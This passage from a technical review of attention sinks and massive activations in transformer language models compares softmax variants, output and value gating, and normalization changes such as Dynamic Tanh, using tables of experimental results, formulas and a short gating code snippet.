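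The table compares several versions in models trained on 10 billion tokens with texts of 512 tokens. The last column shows the share of total attention that goes to the first token.

| Attention | Loss | First-token attention | Attention on other tokens | First token's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.62 | 5.46% | 94.53% | 5.5% |
| Sparsemax | 2.65 | 3.03% | 96.87% | 3.0% |
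| Offset $\tau$ without division by $i$, starting at 0 | 2.75 | 1.66% | 15.13% | 9.9% |
| Offset $\tau/i$, starting at 0 | 2.65 | 4.15% | 37.30% | 10.0% |
| Offset $\tau/i$, starting at −1 | 2.64 | 0.18% | 40.24% | 0.4% |
| Fixed offset of $-1/i$ | 2.67 | 0.54% | 43.16% | 1.2% |

The result depends heavily on the starting value of $\tau$. When $\tau$ started at 0, first-token attention fell slightly, but the first token's share of the remaining attention nearly doubled. Fu and colleagues think these models adapt to a sink early in training, before the offset becomes useful, and that the sink is then hard to remove. The loss was 0.10 higher when the offset was not scaled by $i$, which is consistent with the idea that a fixed cut-off hurt OPT.

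However, the standard model in this comparison had only a weak sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured 46.7% first-token attention in the standard model of their gated-attention study, so Elastic-Softmax had a much weaker sink to reduce.

Elastic-Softmax also slightly worsens performance. Fu and colleagues combined it with a new form of position encoding in a design they call Lazy Attention. At 340 million parameters, removing Elastic-Softmax from that design improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 25.3 to 24.6 and mean benchmark accuracy from 48.0% to 48.4%. Elastic-Softmax also takes two passes over the scores, while Softpick takes one, because the program must compute the full softmax denominator before subtracting the offset.

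### Comparing the changes directly

Most of these results come from different models and datasets. Zuhri and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training one 340-million-parameter design with several kinds of attention for 10,000 steps each:

| Attention | Heads with a sink | Largest absolute hidden-state value |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 271 |
| Softmax-1 | 16.36% | 84 |
| Sink logit | 8.78% | 107 |
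| Output gate | 2.00% | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 59 |
| Rectified numerator and denominator | 25.60% | 312 |

The gate and Softpick had similar results, both much better than those of the two changes that only add a term to the denominator. The runs were too short to compare quality, and there is only one value per design. Softpick's loss penalty appeared only in the larger model, so its good result here doesn't show which change is preferable.

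Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, asks what a model gains from such changes. On this account, a softmax head can't output nothing, which Wang calls abstention, and can't filter irrelevant information out of a value vector that also contains useful information. A gate on the value vectors provides some of both abilities. Suppose that three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and that the gate multiplies their values by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The result is the same as shifting the attention weights to 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36 and then halving the head's output.

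To separate the two effects, Wang trained models with a sink logit, which only allows abstention, and then added a gate computed from each value vector. The table shows how much each step lowered the validation loss, as a mean over three seeds with its standard error:

| Non-embedding parameters | Sink logit, compared with softmax | Value gate, added to the sink logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 |
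| 50 million | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

Wang concludes that abstention accounts for most of the benefit in the smallest model and that filtering contributes as much as abstention in the largest. The evidence that filtering helps more as models grow is fairly strong, but the estimated benefit of abstention at 350 million parameters is barely larger than its standard error. A gate computed from the value alone left the attention sink in place, while a mechanism that depends on the query removed it.

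Wang didn't test clipped, sigmoid or rectified attention. These functions let a head contribute little or nothing, but they remove tokens only for having low scores, regardless of what their value vectors contain. If Wang's account is right, they can provide only the first of the two benefits. That benefit was at most 0.02 in these models, so even a small side effect on training could cancel it. Softpick's penalty at 1.8 billion parameters was more than six times as large.

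## Gating the output of attention

An output gate leaves the softmax unchanged. The attention weights still sum to 1, but the model multiplies each head's output by factors between 0 and 1 before adding it to the residual stream. Bondarenko and colleagues' gate of 2023 already worked this way in small models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared about 30 variants in larger ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the most effective variant, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues note. The gated output is

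$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

$Y$ holds the outputs of the attention heads, with one row per token. $X$ holds the normalized hidden states, from which the heads also compute their queries, keys and values. $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate for token $i$ depends only on that token's hidden state.

In the earlier example, a head with three irrelevant tokens adds (0.33, 1.00) of noise to the residual stream. A gate of 0.02 shrinks this to (0.007, 0.020), the same result as a learned key that takes 98% of the attention. The sigmoid gives 0.02 when its input is about −3.9, however long the text is. A sink's score, by contrast, has to rise with the number of tokens. To take 98% of the attention from $n$ tokens that each score 0, a sink needs a score of $\ln(49n)$, which is 5.0 for three tokens and 12.2 for 4,096. A gated head doesn't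 need this large gap between scores, to which Bondarenko and colleagues attributed the growth of massive activations.

### Where to put the gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues' main experiments used their 15-billion-parameter model, a mixture of experts in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward weights. They tried the gate in five positions:

- **On the queries or on the keys.** These two gates change the scores, but the weights still sum to 1 afterwards, so the head still can't output nothing.
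- **On the values.** This gate can silence a token, but it silences it for every later query at once.
- **On each head's output.** This gate can close one head for one query and leave everything else alone.
- **After the output matrix.** By then the model has mixed the heads together, and the gate can't shut off a single one.

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) compare the five positions mathematically and also single out the gate on the head's output, as the only one guaranteed to shrink a sink's contribution separately for each head and each query. Qiu, Wang and colleagues found that gates on the queries, the keys or the final output barely changed perplexity, and they measured sinks only for gates on the head outputs and on the values.

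Gates also differ in how many factors they compute per token. A per-head gate computes one factor for each head. An elementwise gate computes one for each of the 128 entries of a head's output, or 4,096 across the model's 32 heads. A head-shared gate applies the same 128 factors to every head. Qiu, Wang and colleagues computed these by averaging the elementwise factors over the heads, so the head-shared gate has as many parameters as the elementwise gate, and its weaker results can't be explained by a smaller size.

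They also tested an additive version, $Y' = Y + \mathrm{SiLU}(XW)$, where SiLU is a smooth function without an upper limit. Adding a vector can bring the output to zero only if the vector cancels it, so the gate would have to predict the head's output. The additive version improved perplexity less than the multiplicative one.

### Which gates remove the sink

The table lists the variants by the average value of the gate. Peak activation is the mean of the layer maxima.

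| Variant | Average gate value | Peak activation | First-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 1,053 | 0.467 |
| Elementwise, on head outputs | 0.116 | 94 | 0.048 |
| Per-head, on head outputs | 0.172 | 98 | 0.073 |
| Elementwise, on values | 0.221 | 125 | 0.297 |
| Head-shared, on head outputs | 0.271 | 286 | 0.301 |
| Same for every input, on head outputs | 0.335 | 471 | 0.364 |
| Limited to 0.5–1, on head outputs | 0.653 | 892 | 0.451 |

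Only the elementwise and per-head gates on the head outputs came close to removing the sink. The failures of the other four suggest which properties a gate needs to remove it.

**The gate must depend on the query token.** A value gate depends on the token that the head attends to. Suppose the second token in the example is irrelevant to most queries but matters to one. If the value gate closes on that token, its information is lost to the one query for which it matters. If the gate stays open, the other queries still have to put their attention somewhere else. Ran-Milo's proof relies on the same conflict.

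The gate that is the same for every input fails more completely, because it doesn't let the model compute anything it couldn't before. Multiplying an entry of the head's output by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the corresponding row of the output matrix by that constant. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that this gate improved perplexity by adding a nonlinearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear. The gate's effects, including a peak less than half as high, must come from a change in how training proceeds or from variation between runs.

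The gate must differ between heads because, on the same token, one head's output may be useful while another's is not. A shared gate can't close the second head without also closing the first.

**The gate must be able to come close to zero.** The last variant in the table replaces $\sigma(x)$ with $0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma(x)$, so it can at most halve a head's output. In the example, it would leave (0.17, 0.50) of noise. The gate's average value of 0.653 means the sigmoid averaged 0.31, so training pushed the gate towards its lower limit. The model still kept its sink and most of its massive activations.

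Sinks can also survive when massive activations mostly disappear. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites the head-shared gate as evidence that the two effects are separable, but the value gate is a better example. The value-gated model's activations resemble those of the model with the best gate in every layer, yet 30% of its attention still goes to the first token. The head-shared gate is a weaker example because, although it reduced the average peak activation by almost three quarters, Qiu, Wang and colleagues describe the layer-by-layer pattern of massive activations as comparable to the ungated model's.

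### The same test in a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 7-billion-parameter models, varying both what the gate depends on and how many numbers it has.

| What the gate depends on | Numbers per token | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Hidden state | one per entry | 4.5% | 202 |
| Hidden state | one per head | 6.4% | 186 |
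| Hidden state | one | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (constant) | one per entry | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (constant) | one per head | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (constant) | one | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position in the text | not stated | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | not stated | 31.1% | 1,966 |

They write that the per-entry and per-head gates eliminate sinks entirely, although about one head in twenty still counts as a sink head. The sink ratio isn't comparable with first-token attention, but the variants rank in the same order as in the 15-billion-parameter model. A gate has to depend on the input and differ between heads. Constant gates again roughly halved the peak. Two groups found this in different models, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the same researchers also halved the peak just by training for twice as long.

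The gate computed from the token embedding adds a condition that the other study couldn't test. A token embedding is the vector that represents a word before the first layer. This gate therefore differs between words but has the same value for a given word in every text. It left a sink in 31.1% of heads. Only gates that used the hidden state, which also reflects the preceding words, brought that share below 10%. Whether a head's output is useful seems to depend on the context as well as the current word.

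Two rows have almost the same sink ratio but very different peaks. When the gate was one number per token computed from the hidden state, 31.2% of heads had a sink and the peak activation was 316. When the gate was computed from the token embedding, 31.1% had a sink and the peak was 1,966. So removing sinks isn't the only way a gate affects massive activations.

### Whether a sink is an improvised gate

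A common explanation for these results is that the sink is a gate that the model builds from the first token because the architecture has no other. The algebra supports this. If the first token takes a share $\beta_i$ of the attention and its value vector $v_1$ is close to zero, the sink multiplies the head's output by $1-\beta_i$, as a learned key with a value of zero does. An and colleagues described this implicit scaling factor, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues came to a similar view from their gating experiments.

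If this is right, an explicit gate should make the sink unnecessary only when it can do what the sink does, and the two tables show this pattern. A sink depends on the query, differs between heads and can bring the output close to zero. Gates that lacked any one of these properties left most of the sinks in place.

The explanation also implies that models with and without a gate should add similar amounts to the residual stream. Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured the average size of an entry in the head outputs. In the gated model it was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the size in the ungated model. So heads in a standard model already produce small outputs, presumably because the sink shrinks them. The gate probably shrinks larger outputs by a larger factor, since an average gate value of 0.116 applied regardless of output size would reduce 0.71 only to 0.08.

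A sink logit is a gate too, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also proves, but the factor by which it scales a head's output depends on the attention scores. To close the gate, the head has to keep the scores of all keys low, using the same queries and keys it needs to find relevant tokens. An output gate has its own weights, which may be why it left fewer sinks than a sink logit in Zuhri and colleagues' comparison.

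The improvised-gate account explains less about massive activations. A value gate can't replace the sink, yet it lowered the peak activation from 1,053 to 125. This drop needs a different explanation, and one can be found in the gradients.

### What the gate does to the gradients

During training, each token's value vector receives a gradient from every later token that attends to it. For the first token this gradient is

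$$\nabla_{v_1} = \sum_{t} \alpha_{t1}\,(g_t \odot \delta_t)$$

where $\alpha_{t1}$ is the attention from token $t$ to the first token, $g_t$ is the gate at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient that arrives at the gated output. Without a gate, $g_t$ is 1 everywhere. Suppose that 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention, and that their gradients all have length 1 and point the same way. The first token's value then receives a gradient of length 500. If every gate is 0.1, it receives 50.

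Chen and Yao (2026), whose work Kim and colleagues extend, argue that massive activations are a response to this concentration of gradients. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its length, so the gradient passing back through RMSNorm is divided by the same length. A token whose hidden state is ten times as long therefore receives a tenth of the gradient, so a massive activation reduces the large gradient that the sink causes at the first token.

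Kim and colleagues tested whether the gate weakens all of these together by training models with the architecture of Pythia-410M, a small open research model, on 15 billion tokens. They narrowed the gated model's feed-forward blocks from 4,096 to 3,584 dimensions so that both models had about the same number of parameters. The gradient ratio below compares the gradient at the first token's value with the average at other tokens.

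| Model | First-token attention | Gradient ratio | Peak activation (mean of layer maxima) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no gate | 0.084 | 25.4 | 320 |
| with elementwise gate | 0.013 | 5.7 | 67 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, no gate | 0.147 | 28.2 | not reported |
| with elementwise gate | 0.011 | 4.3 | not reported |

In the gated model, the first token receives 0.013 of the attention, the same share it would get in a 512-token text if a head spread its attention evenly. During training, the ungated small model's peak rose from 8.7 to 320, while the gated model's never exceeded 69.4 at any of 56 checkpoints. The drop was much larger in the 1-billion-parameter models released by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, where the mean of the layer maxima fell 136-fold, from 11,840 to 87, and the largest single value fell 46-fold, from 17,536 to 378. The size of the reduction again depends heavily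 on the choice of statistic.

In another test, Kim and colleagues took the released gated model, kept its attention weights and the incoming gradients fixed, and recomputed the gradient at the first token's value as if every gate were fully open. The actual gradient was far smaller in all layers, and the reduction closely followed how far the gates were closed. This confirms that the gate filters the gradient, but the formula already makes that likely, since it multiplies every term by a number below 1. The experiment doesn't show that the smaller gradient caused the smaller activations, because both fell together with the sink and any of the three could be causing the others.

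Cases where the sink stays are better evidence for the gradient account. A value gate also multiplies the gradient flowing back to the value vector, so it should reduce the gradient pressure behind massive activations without removing the sink, which matches its results. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a modification that weakens only the gradient on the value path, and it had the same pattern of effects. It seems that heads form sinks because they need a gate, and that massive activations then grow because of the gradients that sinks receive.

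The constant gates and the token-embedding gate are harder to explain this way. They also multiply the gradient, yet their peaks stayed near 1,900, possibly because the model can undo a constant gate of 0.5 by doubling the output matrix. This also doubles $\delta_t$ and leaves the gradient at the value unchanged. The calculation by Kim and colleagues holds $\delta_t$ fixed, so it doesn't account for this. The model could undo only the part of the token-embedding gate that is common to all words.

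In the same paper, Kim and colleagues tested whether the gate suppresses the sink's contribution more than the rest of the output. They split the head outputs of the released gated model into 64 components and compared the third of them most aligned with the sink against the third least aligned. The gate kept 4.7% of the energy (the squared size) of the sink-related components and 4.4% of that of the others, so it shrank both about equally. A difference appeared only after they rescaled every dimension to the same variance. The sink-related components then kept 74.0% of their variance and the others 94.5%. When they replaced each token's gate values with their average, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so most of this selectivity came from treating dimensions differently. A per-head gate can't do that but removes sinks almost as well, so the selectivity is probably not why gating works.

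### Weak sinks that remain

Attention to the first token can fall to the level expected if a head spread its attention evenly, while a sink persists at another token. Kim and colleagues replaced one token in each test text with an end-of-sequence token, which separates documents, and varied its position. They measured the average attention it received from all the tokens that could attend to it.

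| Position of the marker | Attention to it, no gate | Attention to it, with gate | Strongest sink in the gated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.037 | in 71% of cases |
| After a quarter of the text | 0.181 | 0.041 | 75% |
| Halfway | 0.199 | 0.055 | 89% |
| After three quarters | 0.237 | 0.086 | 99% |

The gate reduced attention to the marker by a factor of about three to five, but the sink mostly stayed in place. In a 512-token text, a head with evenly spread attention would give about 0.002 of it to a marker three quarters of the way through. The remaining 0.086 is still roughly 40 times that.

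This isn't surprising, because gating leaves the softmax in place, and a head's attention weights must still sum to one even when its gate is closed. Where that attention goes hardly affects the output, so training does little to move it away from a convenient marker. A test for sinks should therefore include such markers and not only the first token. A gate alone may not be enough for someone who wants attention maps without uninformative peaks.

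### Gating the values instead

The main alternative is to gate each token's value vector before the head adds the values up. In the version that Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested, the gate depends on the hidden state of the token that the value comes from. Value-State Gated Attention, a 2025 design by Bu, Zhong and colleagues, computes the gate from the value vector itself. In simplified form,

$$v_s' = g_s v_s, \qquad g_s = \sigma(w \cdot v_s)$$

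where $w$ is a learned vector. A token can then have an ordinary value vector and still contribute almost nothing when its gate is closed.

Kim and colleagues worked out how this changes the gradient. Since the value also controls its own gate, the derivative has two parts, which share the factor $g_s$:

$$\frac{\partial v_s'}{\partial v_s} = g_s\left[\,I + (1-g_s)\,v_s w^\top\right]$$

The first part, $g_s I$, shrinks the gradient, as an output gate does, but the second can enlarge it. For example, when the gate is half open, $v_s$ has length 2, and $w$ has length 3, the upper limit on the factor is $0.5 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 6) = 2$, so the gradient isn't guaranteed to shrink. When the gate is almost closed, both parts are close to zero. An output gate has no second part, because the gate depends on a different token's hidden state and not on the value it scales. Kim and colleagues compared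 only the formulas and didn't train a model with the value-state design.

In Wang's experiments, too, a gate computed from the value alone lowered the loss but left the sink in place. A value gate is therefore a reasonable choice for reducing massive activations, or for use alongside another change, but it doesn't replace an output gate for removing the sink.

### Adding a gate to a model

In PyTorch-style code, an elementwise output gate takes two extra lines:

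```
x = norm(h)                        # (batch, tokens, d_model)
y = attention(x)                   # (batch, tokens, heads, d_head)
g = torch.sigmoid(x @ W_gate)      # (batch, tokens, heads * d_head)
y = y * g.view_as(y)
h = h + y.flatten(-2) @ W_out
```

For a per-head gate, `W_gate` has one column per head, and each gate value multiplies every entry of its head's output. This multiplication must happen before `W_out` mixes the heads. If the starting weights are small, every gate begins near 0.5. Sebastian Raschka's *gated attention* notes that the gate doesn't change the key and value cache or how attention scales with the length of the text. During generation, the program computes the gate only for the current token and doesn't need to store it. The gate doesn't read or change the attention weights, so it works with fast attention code that doesn't expose them.

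The elementwise gate adds a matrix about the size of the query matrix to every layer, which came to 201 million parameters in the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu, Wang and colleagues. That is 1.3% of the total but about 8% of the parameters active for each token, because every token passes through the gate. In LLaMA2-7B, an elementwise gate would add 537 million parameters, also about 8%. A per-head gate added 1.6 million in the first model and would add 4.2 million in the second, less than 0.1% in each case. The two gates had similar effects on sinks and massive activations in both studies, so the per-head gate can remove them with far fewer added parameters. Both Qiu, Wang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the model's size constant.

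Qiu, Wang and colleagues report that gating adds less than 2% to running time, but they don't give separate figures for the two gates. The elementwise gate needs a second large matrix multiplication on the same input. The time it adds depends on how well the code combines this multiplication with the computation of queries, keys and values, so it is worth measuring on one's own hardware.

The following statistics, logged separately for each layer and head, show whether the gate is working:

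- **The average gate value.** In the model that lost its sink, it was 0.116 overall. An average that stays near 0.5 suggests that the gate has learned little.
- **The spread across tokens.** A head whose gate is 0.1 on every token isn't gating anything, because its output matrix could do the same scaling. The average alone would make it look like a success.
- **The share of tokens on which the gate is nearly closed,** for example below 0.01. If that share is close to 100% for a head, the head may have stopped contributing, like the dead heads in Softpick models.
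- **The size of the head's output before and after the gate.**
- **The attention that gets through to the output.** Kim and colleagues multiply each token's attention to the first token by the size of that token's gate, add up the results and divide by the total attention to the first token. If a head gives the first token 60% of its attention but this ratio is 0.02, the sink is still visible in the attention map but adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A high ratio means that the head is still relying on the first token and not on the gate.

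## Changing the normalization layers instead of attention

An output gate lets an attention head add nothing to the hidden state without using a sink, and massive activations shrink as a side effect. Researchers have also targeted massive activations directly by changing how the network normalizes its hidden states, without changing the softmax. Attention weights in such a model must still sum to one, so each head still has to assign any surplus attention to some token.

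Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested three changes of this kind in their 7-billion-parameter design and kept all other training settings fixed:

| Normalization | Peak activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Block inputs and outputs | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Block outputs, queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

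The peak fell by a factor of between 7 and 42, but at least 42% of heads still had a sink, and perplexity hardly changed. Heads can therefore form sinks without massive activations. Only the peak of 92 is low enough to rule out massive activations by itself, because the definition requires a value above 100. The peak of 520 would still count if the median were about 0.5 or lower, and the peak of 153 if it were about 0.15 or lower.

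### Normalizing what a block adds

In pre-norm, a block's output enters the residual stream at whatever size the block produces. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the end of the block:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big)$$

No entry of a normalized vector can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A single block in LLaMA2-7B adds about 2,600 to one dimension. With sandwich normalization, at least 41 blocks would have to put their whole output into that dimension to reach the same value.

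This limit is less strict than it seems, because RMSNorm also multiplies each dimension by a learned scale. If the scale for one dimension grows to 8, a single block can add 512 to that dimension. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models normalize both the inputs and the outputs of their blocks, yet Owen and colleagues found massive activations in all five they examined. In several of these models the values rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if each block can add only a limited amount. In Gemma 3 they became too large for 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose maximum is about 65,500. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced this to the output normalization.

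The third design in the table keeps the output normalization but replaces the normalization at the block's input with normalization of the queries and keys after the head computes them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from the peak of 92 that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But a massive activation could still fix a key's direction in this design, because normalizing the key afterwards doesn't change its direction. The model may instead have avoided massive activations because the head now computes its value vectors from the unnormalized hidden state. A massive activation would make the sink's value vector very long unless the matching row of the value matrix were close to zero, and a sink needs a short value vector.

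Sun, Canziani and colleagues took this use of query and key normalization from OLMo, a family of open models. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in OLMo-7B from July 2024 but none in OLMo-2-7B from November 2024, although the two models may differ in other ways that matter.

Post-norm, an older layout, normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, it lowered the sink ratio only from 18.18% to 13.54%. Massive activations still appeared just before the normalization, so recording hidden states only after the normalization would miss them.

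### Replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that normalization layers in trained networks treat most values almost linearly and squash extreme ones, which gives an S-shaped curve. They proposed replacing each layer with a function of that shape:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Each layer learns a single number $\alpha$ and two vectors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, with one entry per dimension. In a vision transformer, $\alpha$ stayed close to the inverse of the inputs' standard deviation throughout training, so it partly normalizes them. But $\alpha$ is the same for every token, while RMSNorm computes a separate factor for each.

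The token from the first section has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two dimensions and 0.2 in the other 4,094. RMSNorm turns the large values into 55 and 33 and each 0.2 into 0.004, so the two large entries make up more than 99.99% of the vector's squared length. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, Dynamic Tanh turns both large values into 1 and each 0.2 into 0.1. The ordinary dimensions then make up 95% of the squared length, and the output keeps the information they encode. A value of 10 would also become almost exactly 1, so the model gains nothing by making it larger.

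Dynamic Tanh therefore prevents massive activations from turning a token into a nearly constant vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found from the attention patterns that the model still used the first token as its reference point, but they did not identify how. Many moderate values may serve the same function as two enormous ones. The first token attends only to itself, so training can give it a distinctive hidden state without a large value in any dimension.

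Owen and colleagues also found that attention still concentrated on a few tokens in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with Dynamic Tanh, though less than in the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead found that the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 61.0%. The two groups used different measures. Owen and colleagues compared average attention maps for one short sentence and did not count heads.

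### Removing massive activations from a trained model

The sinks in these experiments survived in models that never had large massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao and colleagues instead removed massive activations from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a trained model that had already adapted to them.

The massive activations in this model reach about 400 and come from the feed-forward block of the second layer. Mao and colleagues traced them to one of the block's 2,048 input dimensions, dimension 894. The first token has a normalized value of about 8.8 in that dimension, while its other entries are below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random vectors, it produced massive activations if the largest entry was in dimension 894, but not if it was in dimension 0 or 1742. They found one such dimension in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

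For a large value $x$ in the controlling dimension, they prove that the block's output approaches $x^2 y^*$, where the vector $y^*$ depends only on the block's weights. This modifies the earlier explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who assumed that the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged. Of the six models, only LLaMA2-7B came close to meeting that assumption. The output can still grow quadratically because the function passes large positive inputs and blocks large negative ones. The sign of $x$ therefore matters, and in LLaMA-3.2-1B a large negative value in dimension 894 does not trigger massive activations.

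Mao and colleagues then overwrote this one value for the first token in ten sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. It received 0.89 of the attention with the original value and about 0.46 when the value was set to −7.5 or lower. At −25, they confirmed that the massive activations had disappeared.

The results between these values are harder to explain. Attention to the first token stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including zero, where dimension 894 contributes nothing to the block's output. Perhaps other dimensions can also trigger massive activations, or a much smaller activation is enough for a sink. Mao and colleagues show the hidden states only at +25 and −25, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

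Removing the massive activations roughly halved attention to the first token, to 0.46. Not all of that is evidence of a sink, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over a ten-token sentence would give the first token 0.29 on average. The measurement also covers only the next layer, so a sink could form again later in the network. Still, this model's sink clearly depended on massive activations, while models trained with different normalization formed sinks without them. This is probably because the finished model's query and key matrices learned to identify the first token by its massive activations, and changing one value doesn't retrain them.

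### Why studies disagree about the cost of Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The final loss with Dynamic Tanh was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm at every size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found no cost, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues found a large one in a 2-billion-parameter model. The results of Owen and colleagues, in the middle column, are close to those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues:

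| | 7 billion parameters (Sun, Canziani) | 1 billion (Owen) | 2 billion (Qiu, Huang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Highest learning rate, RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0043 |
| Highest learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| Peak activation, RMSNorm | 3,818 | 1,416 | 6,000 |
| Peak activation, Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 47 | 73 |
| Quality, RMSNorm | perplexity 10.1 | accuracy 50.3% | loss 1.964 |
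| Quality, Dynamic Tanh | perplexity 10.0 | accuracy 49.9% | loss 2.216 |

Qiu, Huang and colleagues report a loss increase of 0.259, but the two losses in the table differ by 0.252. The 0.259 figure is the difference from their model with an output gate. Either increase corresponds to about 30% higher perplexity.

Their Dynamic Tanh model diverged at 0.0043, the standard model's learning rate, and at 0.001. It trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. The other two groups used rates of 0.0003 and 0.0006, so their stable training doesn't contradict this result. The groups disagree only about model quality at these low rates.

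The low learning rate could explain much of the higher loss, though nobody has tested this directly. Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared Dynamic Tanh at 0.0005 with RMSNorm at a rate 8.6 times as high, and report no RMSNorm run at 0.0005. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues lowered the learning rate of their standard model eightfold, from 0.0006 to 0.000075, perplexity rose from 10.0 to 11.8, a loss increase of 0.17. If the 2-billion-parameter model responded similarly, about two thirds of its gap would come from the learning rate. That part of the gap would still be a result of using Dynamic Tanh, which needed the lower rate.

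Differences in tuning are another plausible cause. For language models, Zhu, Chen and colleagues added a learned factor after the embedding layer and tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ for each model size. Larger models needed smaller values, as did higher learning rates in vision transformers. Owen and colleagues also scaled the embeddings and had to tune the spread of the starting weights, because other settings gave drastically worse benchmark results. Qiu, Huang and colleagues describe a search over learning rates but mention neither a search over $\alpha$ nor a factor after the embedding. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, two of the four people who wrote *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, had also worked on Dynamic Tanh, so that group probably knew what tuning it needed.

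Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue instead that large values help a standard model train because they make RMSNorm and softmax shrink everything else, and that Dynamic Tanh removes this mechanism from the normalization layers. Adding an output gate to attention let their Dynamic Tanh model train at a learning rate of 0.0043, although 0.002 worked better and gave a loss of 2.041. A second gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer lowered the loss to 1.969, which is 0.018 above the RMSNorm model with the same two kinds of gate. This fits their explanation, but the gates also allowed a learning rate four times as high, which could account for part of the improvement. Training the standard model at 0.0005, and the Dynamic Tanh model at higher rates with a tuned $\alpha$, would help separate the two effects.

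*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) proposes a successor to Dynamic Tanh, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, where erf is another S-shaped function and $s$ shifts the curve. The paper reports better results than RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences, but these results don't show whether the function is also better for language models.

### Residual sinks and the rescaling account

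Qiu, Huang and colleagues base their argument mainly on residual sinks, the fixed dimensions that are large on nearly all tokens. They attribute the peak of 2,800 in their model with an output gate mainly to these dimensions. Residual sinks can't be a by-product of the softmax, because they persisted in a model with linear attention, which has no softmax. That model had no massive activations, but its peak was still 510.

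One proposal is that a residual sink controls the size of the other dimensions. If every entry of a 2,048-dimensional hidden state is 1, RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. If one entry grows to 100, the vector's length rises from 45 to 110, and RMSNorm shrinks all the other entries to 0.41. The large entry itself becomes 41, but the learned scale that follows can shrink it again.

The same pattern appeared in a larger model with 24.6 billion parameters. Dimension 304 was large on all tokens, and its learned scale fell as low as 0.004, while most other scales stayed near 1. An attention sink works similarly, with a short value vector in place of the small learned scale.

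The same researchers prove a bound on the size of the normalized vector. If one dimension $d$ makes up a share $r = |h_d|/\lVert h\rVert$ of the vector's length, and its learned scale is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest scale $\lambda_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\rVert_{\mathrm{rms}} \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2r^2}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square size after normalization and scaling. In the example, $r$ is 0.91, so with $\varepsilon = 0.004$ the bound is $0.41\,\lambda_{\max}$. When $r$ is 0.99, it is $0.14\,\lambda_{\max}$. The bound shows that a residual sink can rescale the other dimensions, but it doesn't show that training produces residual sinks for this purpose.

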